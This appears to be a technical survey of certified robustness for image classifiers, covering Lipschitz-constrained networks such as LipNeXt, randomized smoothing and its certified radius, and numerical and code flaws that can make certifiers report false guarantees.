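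Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved a corresponding result in ℓ2, that ReLU networks with residual layers like CPL can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The residual layers can compute maximums and minimums exactly, so the networks can represent every 1-Lipschitz function of this type, and these functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions.

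The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't separately limit the norm of the first linear layer, which networks in practice restrict to 1. Murari and colleagues could not show that networks with this restriction can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. They therefore designed another network in which every layer has an explicit limit, and proved that it can approximate all these functions with a width of d + 3 for d inputs, if the depth is unlimited.

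Both results concern functions with one output. One output is enough for two classes, because the score can be the signed distance to the boundary, but a classifier with ten classes outputs ten scores. Murari and colleagues extended one result to several outputs, but the approximating networks may then have a Lipschitz constant above 1. None of these theorems shows how large a network a good approximation would need, or whether training will find one.

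### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, use attention layers, which replace each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights depend on products of the items, which can make the layer's slope arbitrarily large.

A sequence of three numbers is enough to show this. In the simplest attention layer, the output for item xᵢ is an average in which item xⱼ has a weight proportional to e^(xᵢxⱼ). Let the items be 0, t and −t. All three weights for the first item are then equal, so its output is 0. If we raise the first item from 0 to a small number δ, the weights shift towards t and away from −t, and the output rises by about

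δ(2t² + 1)/3.

The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Bounding the inputs gives a finite constant, but that constant grows with the square of the bound.

Brau and colleagues describe several modified attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant. One replaces the dot products with squared distances, but its bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another compares vectors by the angle between them, which removes the effect of their magnitude. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

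### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network can be 1-Lipschitz and still have margins too small to certify a useful radius. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the usual target on CIFAR-10, requires a margin of √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is only slightly lower at this margin than for a guess. With two classes and a margin of M, it is ln(1 + e⁻ᴹ), which falls from 0.69 at M = 0 to 0.60 at M = 0.2. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower the loss by scaling up its weights, as an ordinary network can.

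Two adjustments adapt cross-entropy to small margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced an offset m, which training subtracts from the correct class's score, and later work added a temperature t. With two classes the loss becomes

t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

At a low temperature, this loss is close to max(0, m − M), so images whose margin exceeds m hardly affect training. At a high temperature, larger margins continue to lower the loss. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce ordinary accuracy. Prach and colleagues used t = 0.25 and an offset of about 0.4, twice the margin they needed, to allow for smaller margins on new images.

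Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, adds an "uncertain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. If the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and √2Lε is 0.2, the uncertain class scores 0.7. The top class still has the highest score, so the image is certified at radius ε. If √2Lε is 0.5, the uncertain class has the highest score, 1.0, so the image isn't certified. Training with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the uncertain one, rewards answers that are both correct and certified.

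A later loss, EMMA, uses a separate offset for each class and adjusts these offsets for every image. According to Brau and colleagues, this focuses training on the rival class that is close, instead of requiring the same large radius against all rival classes.

Lai and colleagues based their logit annealing loss on the idea that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. They support this with a theorem showing that the minimum of a margin-based loss is higher for a more restricted family of functions. They also found that an earlier method's reward for larger margins could dominate training. Their loss reduces the influence of images whose margins are already large, so that training concentrates on the rest.

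### Training with a local bound

*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a local bound during training as well as afterwards. For each image, the method finds the ReLU units that stay off throughout the allowed ball, deletes their rows and columns from the weight matrices, and multiplies the spectral norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns cannot increase a spectral norm, so the result never exceeds the product bound.

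Giving each ReLU a trainable upper limit can make more units constant. A unit whose input stays above the limit has a constant output, so it drops out of the bound just as a unit that stays off does. An extra loss term makes units more likely to stay in one of these two flat zones. The same clipping works for MaxMin.

The local bound helps most when it is used during training. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, a ReLU network trained with an earlier method, box constrained propagation, had a certified accuracy of 51.3%. Applying the local bound to the finished network raised this to 51.8%, while training with the local bound gave 54.3%.

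The choice of activation made a larger difference in the same experiments. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised GloRo's certified accuracy from 49.3% to 58.4% and its ordinary accuracy from 70.7% to 77.0%. Combining MaxMin with the local bound gave a certified accuracy of 60.7%.

The local bound requires new spectral norms for every image. For one layer, power iteration needed 137 steps on average to converge. Huang and colleagues skipped images that the global bound already certified or on which an attack could fool the network, so only 13.8% of the test set needed the local bound. During training, they ran only two steps per pass, starting from vectors saved in the previous pass. When the two steps started from random vectors instead, the norm estimates were too inaccurate and certified accuracy fell to 0.5%.

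### Does the choice of layer matter?

Papers that introduce a new layer often use a larger network or longer training than their predecessors, which makes their results hard to compare. Prach and colleagues compared seven types of layer using the same network design, loss and training time (24 hours on one graphics processor). They used the MaxMin activation throughout and tested up to four network sizes for each layer. The table shows each layer's best certified accuracy at radius 36/255, and the ordinary accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 network. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

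| Layer | Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 certified | Tiny ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | matrix exponential | 76.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| CPL | residual layer | 76.8% | 65.2% | 20.3% |
| LOT | nearest orthogonal matrix | 76.6% | 64.6% | 21.9% |
| SLL | CPL with AOL-style rescaling | 75.3% | 62.8% | 18.8% |
| AOL | rescaled columns | 73.7% | 61.5% | 21.0% |
| BCOP | kernel built from orthogonal matrices | 74.6% | 61.5% | 17.2% |
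| Cayley | Cayley transform | 74.2% | 61.1% | 19.5% |

Exactly orthogonal layers did not consistently do better. CPL, which can shrink some directions, came second on CIFAR-10, while Cayley layers, which are orthogonal, came last. Prach and colleagues found no sign that layers which shrink some directions caused vanishing gradients, the problem orthogonal layers are usually meant to prevent. They suggest that it helps more if a layer can easily pass its input through unchanged, as SOC, CPL and SLL can. Hu and colleagues add that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, so they may differ less from orthogonal layers than their formulas suggest.

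Speed and memory may matter as much as accuracy. The largest LOT network did not fit in 80 GB of memory. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL after considering all three. They suggested AOL or BCOP for applications where the trained network must run fast, since after training these layers take no longer than ordinary convolutions.

The ranking of layers also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer, including Cayley, SOC, LOT and their own BRO, on CIFAR-10 with extra generated training images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and Cayley layers reached 77.7%.

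### LipNeXt

The most accurate of these designs so far is LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled up to two billion parameters. It uses neither convolutions nor attention. Each block performs the following steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell where in the image they are.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, with equal shares moving up, down, left and right.
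4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add an offset.
5. Apply the absolute value to three quarters of the channels.

Every step preserves length except the additions, which do not affect the slope, and the absolute value, which can shorten a change only when a number crosses zero. The shifts spread information across the image as the blocks repeat. The network ends by computing the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

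Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around the edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. As stated, the theorem is false for very large kernels. For example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves length on a signal of four values that wraps around. The theorem holds for kernels up to half as wide as the image, which includes the small kernels in normal use.

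Manifold training keeps the matrices R and M orthogonal. Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but the steps in a large network are small, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. For the smallest steps, Hu and colleagues keep only I + A + A²/2, which stretches lengths by less than one part in a million. They remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

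The design's certified accuracy depends heavily on the shifts. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, removing them lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Replacing the partial absolute value with MaxMin had little effect, giving 72.7%.

The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

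| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236 million | no | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
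| BRO layers | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Lai and colleagues built BRONet from BRO layers. At a similar size, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet, by 0.6 percentage points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Generated images make a bigger difference, raising the certified accuracy of networks with BRO layers by 8 to 12 points. Without generated images, AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, but its ordinary accuracy is much lower.

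Lipschitz certificates had long performed poorly on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet, an earlier residual network, uses a penalty to limit its product bound. Each cell in the table below gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for radius 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
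| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the small radius, the larger LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's when BRONet is trained with generated images. LipNeXt did not use such images, so the comparison may understate its potential. LipNeXt improves more clearly on LiResNet at radius 1, but even there it certifies only about half of the images it classifies correctly. The two radii require separately trained networks, so no single LipNeXt achieves both results.

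Hu and colleagues also tested how certified accuracy changes with network size, using 400 of the ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, raising the number of channels from 1,024 to 4,096 increased certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, raising the number of blocks from 8 to 64 increased it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but going to 128 blocks did not increase it further.

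## Can adding random noise make any network Lipschitz?

Randomized smoothing doesn't need the restrictions on every layer that the certifiable networks in the previous section depend on. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The resulting classifier has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the input moves in ℓ2 distance, even if the original network has no finite Lipschitz constant.

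In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, the noise δ is Gaussian: each of its entries is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If f is the original, or base, classifier, the smoothed classifier g returns

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + δ) = c).

### Why the smoothed score is Lipschitz

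Let h be 1 where the base classifier returns class c and 0 elsewhere. The smoothed score p(x) is the average of h over noisy copies of x. Although h jumps at the boundary, p is continuous, because moving x slightly barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns probabilities back into positions on the bell curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.999 becomes 3.09. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. For σ = 1, it has three steps:

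1. The slope of p in a direction u of length 1 is the average of h(x + X)(X·u), where X is the noise.
2. For a given value of p, this average is largest if h is 1 exactly where X·u is largest, which means on one side of a flat boundary. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the bell curve.
3. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1.

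For other noise levels σ, measuring distances in units of σ gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The proof's only assumption about the network is that h lies between 0 and 1.

The limit cannot be lowered, because some classifiers reach it. Suppose a classifier with one input x returns class A whenever x is below a threshold t. The smoothed score for A is then Φ((t − x)/σ), and applying Φ⁻¹ gives (t − x)/σ, a straight line with slope −1/σ.

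### The certified radius

Let pA be the smoothed score of the top class at x and pB that of the runner-up. If the input moves by a distance r, Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most r/σ. The two cannot meet before

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Without Φ⁻¹, the certificate would be weaker. Each score p can change at a rate of up to 0.4/σ, which is 0.8 here, so a gap of 0.8 between two scores could close within a distance of 0.5. Even a gap of 1, the largest possible, would certify a radius of only 0.63. The formula with Φ⁻¹ has no such ceiling because it uses the fact that p can change only slowly near 0 or 1.

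Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified if pA and pB are the only facts known about the base classifier. The worst case is a linear classifier. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing leaves the decisions unchanged, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

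1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Use the count to find a lower limit on pA that is valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. Replace pB with 1 minus this limit, which makes the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). If the limit is 1/2 or less, return no certificate.

In the example above, relying on a finite sample reduces the certified radius only a little. If 90% of the copies get the top class, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.55 and 100,000 certify 0.63. Large radii are harder to certify because they require a pA very close to 1. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit on pA is only 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius at the following values.

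| Noisy copies | Lower limit on pA | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but hides more of the image. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

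Replacing pB with 1 − pA also wastes information when the votes are spread over many classes. If pA is 0.4 and pB is 0.1, the original formula gives a radius of 0.26 for σ = 0.5, but the procedure above returns no certificate. Bounding every class separately avoids this, but on ImageNet it means dividing the permitted error of 0.001 among 1,000 classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses the first batch of samples to merge the rare classes into one group. This usually leaves three to five groups to bound and needs no extra runs of the network.

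### What the guarantee covers and costs

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may return a different answer from the base network. Suppose a network with one input returns A between −0.1 and 0.1 and B everywhere else. At x = 0 it returns A, but with σ = 0.5 only 16% of the noisy copies fall in that interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns B, with a certified radius of 0.5. This certificate is valid, but it doesn't show how robust the base network's answer is.

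The guarantee is also probabilistic. If each certified radius is allowed a 0.001 chance of error, a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten invalid radii on average. In use, the program also estimates the smoothed prediction from samples, and it declines to answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote so close to a tie that the program often declines to answer even though the true majority has not changed.

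Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics processor. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken about two months, so the evaluation used only 500 of them. Prediction without certification is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the program returned no answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%.

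### Making the base network tolerate noise

Any network can be smoothed, but the certified radius is useful only if the network usually classifies noisy images correctly. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√n for an input with n values. For a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.5, the length is about 194, roughly a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues first changed each image to fool the smoothed classifier, then trained on noisy copies of the changed images. At a radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet.

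Later work mostly removes the noise before classification. Carlini and colleagues introduced a method that passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the two models together form a single base classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, identify a weakness in this approach. If the true noise is σε and the diffusion model's estimate is σε̂, the cleaned image is

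x + σ(ε − ε̂),

so any error in the estimate remains in the picture. They trained the classifier on the noise whose leftover errors confused it most, and report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Why smoothing is weak in ℓ∞

Converted to ℓ∞, the example's radius of 0.64 covers changes of up to about three brightness steps in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than half a step in a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

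Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider a classifier that looks only at the sum of all n input values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value changes the sum by about σ√n, because most of it cancels. An attacker who adds ε to every value changes the sum by εn. Setting ε = σ/√n therefore moves the sum by one standard deviation of its noise, whatever the noise's distribution. Uniform noise between −b and b is even worse in high dimensions, because the ℓ∞ radius it can certify is below 2b/n.

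Increasing σ in proportion to √n would compensate, but that much noise may destroy the image. Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution versions of the same image tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels can be averaged. Averaging helps when the extra pixels repeat information, but not when the classifier depends on fine detail.

These limits apply to certificates based only on the class probabilities. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) therefore studies how more information about the base classifier could enlarge the radius. The base network's Lipschitz constant is one example.

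### Using the base network's Lipschitz constant

The worst case in the smoothing proof is a score that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. If the base network's score has Lipschitz constant L, it cannot jump. The steepest it can do is rise along a ramp of width 1/L. At the middle of the ramp, the smoothed score's slope is L times the probability that the noise stays on the ramp:

L · erf(1/(2√2 · Lσ)),

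where erf is the error function, which gives the probability that normal noise stays within a symmetric range. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this is a valid bound for every such score. It is never worse than L or than smoothing's own limit of 0.4/σ. The gain is largest when those two are equal. With L = 1 and σ = 0.4, for example, both are about 1 and the combined bound is 0.79, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger.

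The test of the bound used a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image. All three certificates below divide the margin by √2 times a Lipschitz bound and do not use Φ⁻¹.

| Lipschitz bound from | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the base network | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 0.004 s |
| smoothing | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 0.9 s |
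| both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 0.9 s |

The combination performs best at every radius, but its base network was weak by current standards. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.14 with a single run.

For ordinary networks, the obstacle is again finding a valid L. In 2025, Delattre and colleagues compared product bounds with the steepest local slopes they found by search. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, the product bound was 3.19 × 10¹² and the steepest slope found was 25. With L in the trillions, the combined formula gives no improvement over smoothing alone. For LiResNet, whose training limits the product bound, the bound was 9 and the steepest slope found was 7.9.

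The same paper derives a radius from the local Lipschitz constant, which helps most when the vote is close. On CIFAR-10, this radius brought the estimated robustness of a LiResNet closer to its accuracy under attack. The experiment used slopes found by search, so the paper presents the result as an explanation of the gap, not a guarantee.

A small Lipschitz constant L also reduces the number of samples needed to estimate a score to a given precision, because the score's variance under the noise is at most σ²L². The 2023 paper uses this by averaging scores instead of counting votes, and it chooses the conversion from network outputs to scores separately for each image.

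### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares this method with Carlini and colleagues' diffusion approach, using Delattre and colleagues' 2023 measurements of both. Each figure uses the best of three noise levels for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all of a row's figures.

| Dataset and method | Copies | Time per image | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
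| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 100,000 | 7.10 s | 86.7% | 58.3% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with chosen scores | 100,000 | 7.11 s | 88.5% | 60.2% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, diffusion | 10,000 | 6.46 s | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet, with chosen scores | 10,000 | 7.03 s | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% |

Choosing scores improves the results, but the theorem assumes that the classifier uses one fixed conversion, and the program may choose a different one for an altered image.

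Even these older figures exceed those of deterministic networks at larger radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, less than half as many as smoothing does, though its guarantee is deterministic and takes one run of the network instead of 10,000. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) still lists 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input as normal for smoothing.

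Without a diffusion model, certified accuracy is much lower. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) applies ordinary smoothing to a ResNet-110, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per estimate. At radius 0.5, this method certifies 39.2% of the CIFAR-10 test set, but only 24.0% of CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. Certified accuracy on a familiar test set may therefore overstate what to expect on new images.

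In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) add noise both to the input and inside a network with Lipschitz limits. They report certified accuracies at radius 0.5 of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet, but their comparison with other methods is hard to trust. It gives ordinary smoothing 0% on ImageNet at that radius and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues had certified 49%. It also lists several smoothing methods as certifying images at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 6σ, and certifying it under the standard procedure would take about seven billion samples per image.

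*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid most of the sampling by approximating the network as linear near each input and calculating the effect of the noise from a formula, which makes certification almost ten times faster. For changes measured in ℓ1, it reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. These figures depend on the accuracy of the linear approximation, whereas the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues requires no assumption about the network.

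## Can a computed certificate be wrong?

The theorems behind Lipschitz certificates assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The float64 format keeps about 16 digits, float32 about 7 and float16 about 3. A program that applies a correct theorem can therefore still report a radius that is too large. It may underestimate the norm of a weight matrix, rounding in its own calculations may increase the radius, or rounding in the network may make the scores change by more than the Lipschitz bound allows. Programming mistakes can also make the reported radius too large.

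### Norms from below and from above

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M by repeatedly multiplying a vector by M and its transpose, then returning the ratio ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ for the final vector v. The spectral norm is the largest such ratio, so the estimate approaches it from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is usually too low, and dividing a margin by it gives a radius that is too large.

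For example, let M be the 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 2. Suppose the gap between two classes' scores is 2x₁, the first entry of Mx. At x = (1, 0) the gap is 2, and the decision changes at x₁ = 0, a distance of 1 away. Dividing the gap by the true norm gives exactly this distance. Starting from (1, 10), one step of power iteration on MᵀM gives v = (4, 10). The norm estimate ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ is then √164/√116, or about 1.19, which gives a radius of about 1.68. That certificate is false, because a change of size 1.1 is enough to alter the decision.

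Gram iteration, which Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, whose spectral norm is the square of M's, and repeats this n times to get a matrix Aₙ. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. Undoing the n squarings therefore gives a valid upper bound:

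‖M‖₂ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

In the example, one step gives a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal. Its Frobenius norm is √17, and the square root of that is 2.03. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger than the others.

| Steps | Power iteration | Radius | Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 1.971 | 2.236 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 1.682 | 2.031 | 0.985 |
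| 2 | 1.777 | 1.126 | 2.001 | 0.9995 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 1.009 | 2.000002 | 0.999999 |

Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that its estimates were on average 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% too low after 100. Ten steps of Gram iteration took less time than 100 steps of power iteration and gave estimates less than 0.001% too high. If ten norms are each 3.3% too low, their product is 28% too low and the certified radius is 39% too large. An ordinary network's product bound may be loose enough for the certificate to hold despite an error of this size, but that is less likely for a network designed to have a tight bound. Exactly orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because the ratio of output length to input length is the same for every vector.

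The entries of Aₙ soon become too large or too small to store, so the program rescales the matrix at every step and has to undo the rescaling at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that without this last step, the result is no longer an upper bound.

The bound also holds only for the matrix that the program analyses. For convolutions, the fast version of Gram iteration assumes that an image's edges wrap around, but most networks pad the edges with zeros. For one layer of a ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues list a bound of 4.39 with wrapping, which is below the norm of 4.41 that power iteration found with zero padding.

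### False certificates from GloRo's code

The code that Leino and colleagues released for their GloRo method estimates norms by power iteration. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make this code issue false certificates.

The most damaging flaw was in a step that rescales the vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. If a layer's weights are small enough, the vector's length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is much shorter than 1 and the estimated norm is too low.

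To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. With ReLU these changes cancel, so the network was as fragile as before, but the code's estimates of its Lipschitz constants shrank. The code computed a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 test images, or 13.2%, could really be robust. Someone could publish such a network with its false certified accuracy, and anyone who checked it with the same code would get the same result.

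The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. When it compared the top score with the others, it excluded every score equal to the top one instead of only the top class's own score. If all the scores are equal, no scores are left to compare and the code certifies any radius, even though the input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this attack works on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

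The third flaw was rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of float32's normal range, the computed Lipschitz constants became exactly 0, so the code certified every input at every radius.

### Rounding inside the certifier

Less extreme numbers can also cause false certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) attacks linear classifiers, for which the formula |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ gives the exact distance to the boundary. If rounding error makes the result too large, the certified radius extends past the boundary. The attack moves the input towards the boundary by the certified distance, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values.

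On linear classifiers with random weights, the attack succeeded about half the time when ordinary floating-point code measured the size of the change. When success required proof that the change's true size was within the certified radius, the rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23% without that proof and 0.16% with it. Much of the apparent failure came from mismeasuring the change, but some certificates were still false.

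Most of these errors are tiny. For one MNIST image, the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. But subtracting a small constant from every radius would not reliably correct them, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues deliberately chose weights and inputs that produced an error of about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Using the lower limit of the radius reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

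Tobler and colleagues avoided rounding errors by computing with exact fractions. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier bounds norms by Gram iteration, shortens the fractions to 16 decimal places after each step, and adds a bound on the discarded amount. The correctness proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

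The exact calculation barely lowers certified accuracy. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, the verified program reached 95.40%, 0.01 percentage points below GloRo's own code. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, it reached 35.95%, 0.22 points below GloRo's code. The main drawback is the time needed to compute the norms, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

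### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, a limitation that Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. A network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function, because its output changes in small jumps and two inputs on either side of a jump can be extremely close together.

A loose Lipschitz bound does not always leave enough room for these jumps. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found counterexamples for all three networks from the Dafny study. In float32, the false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In float16, the radii reached 0.009. A search at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found no ordinary 8-bit images that refuted a float32 certificate.

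The result changed when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors larger. He added a million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled this with offsets in the output layer. Offsets do not appear in the product bound, so the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. But neighbouring float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to either 0.30 or 0.33 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125.

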